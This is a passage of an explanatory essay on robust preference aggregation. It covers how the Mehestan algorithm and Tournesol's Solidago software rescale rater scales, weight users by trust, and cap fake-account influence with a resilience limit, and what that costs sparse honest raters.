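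All the honest voters in these tests had the same preferences, so the tests could not show what happens to a minority. Rescaling also assumes that a rater's overall harshness or generosity reflects only how they use the scale. If an annotator rates every prompt 20 points less harmful than others do because she thinks AI systems should refuse less, Mehestan removes that difference. This keeps her ranking of the prompts but discards her opinion of how harmful they are overall.

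### Tournesol

The Tournesol project uses an adapted version of Mehestan to score YouTube videos. Users see two videos and mark on a sliding scale which one YouTube should recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) describes the software, which has run the platform since September 2023. By the 2024 revision, more than 10,000 users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, or about 19 comparisons per user.

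That is too few for the original algorithm, which was also too slow for Tournesol's small server. The software therefore takes its common scale from the 100 users who have compared the most videos and have at least a minimal trust score, and fits everyone else to it. People who answered little still affect the scores of videos they compared, but not the scale. They also affect those scores less, because the software gives uncertain estimates less influence. A later step, which sets the spread of the scores, weights each user's scores by one over the number of videos they compared, so that it counts people instead of answers.

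Influence also depends on trust. A user gains trust when they register an email address from an institution where it is hard to open many accounts, or when trusted users vouch for them. If 20 users with no trust rate a video that nobody else has rated, they share the voting power of two trusted users, or a tenth of a vote each. Private ratings count half as much as public ones because outsiders can't audit them. Hoang and colleagues note that people may need privacy when they recommend criticism of their government or employer, so this rule gives less weight to people who have reason to keep their ratings private.

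Tournesol aims for the score that only a fifth of users fall below, rather than the median. A video that half the users love and half hate therefore scores worse than one that nearly everyone likes. Objections from a large minority can lower a video's score considerably, but those from a minority well below a fifth have little effect.

### The price of protection

In an ordinary average, a single person can set the score of an item that nobody else has rated. The special median in Mehestan's last step prevents this. It chooses the value z that minimises

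z²/(2L) + Σ |z − score|

The first term pulls z toward zero, and each rater pulls it toward their own score with the same limited force. If m people all score an item 1, z is m × L, up to a maximum of 1.

| People who give the item a score of 1 | L = 1 | L = 0.1 | L = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With L at 1, one fake account can give an unrated item the maximum score. With L at 0.05, five fake accounts can raise it only a quarter of the way to the maximum. Five honest people who are the item's only raters are limited in the same way, because the algorithm cannot distinguish them from fake accounts. Mehestan as a whole is stricter than the table, because it uses L/7 in each step to keep the total effect within L.

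The limit therefore weakens honest raters most on items that few people rate, such as an answer offering religious comfort that only a few believers have judged. In simulations, Hoang and colleagues found that the software hardly adjusted people's scales when the limit was too low, and that a higher limit gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy.

Sparse unanimity is a modest guarantee because it applies only when everyone agrees. A stronger guarantee would ensure that an algorithm recovers any preference shared by a majority of sufficiently active voters, but Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm with Lipschitz resilience can provide it. If they are right, strict protection against manipulation can leave majorities as well as minorities without a guarantee, although an algorithm could still recover the majority's preference in most real cases.

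The conflict is less severe for a developer who recruits annotators and checks their identities, because fake accounts are then a smaller threat. The developer can set a high limit and let a few honest people decide the score of an item that only they have rated. An open platform has to keep the limit low or find more people to rate such items.
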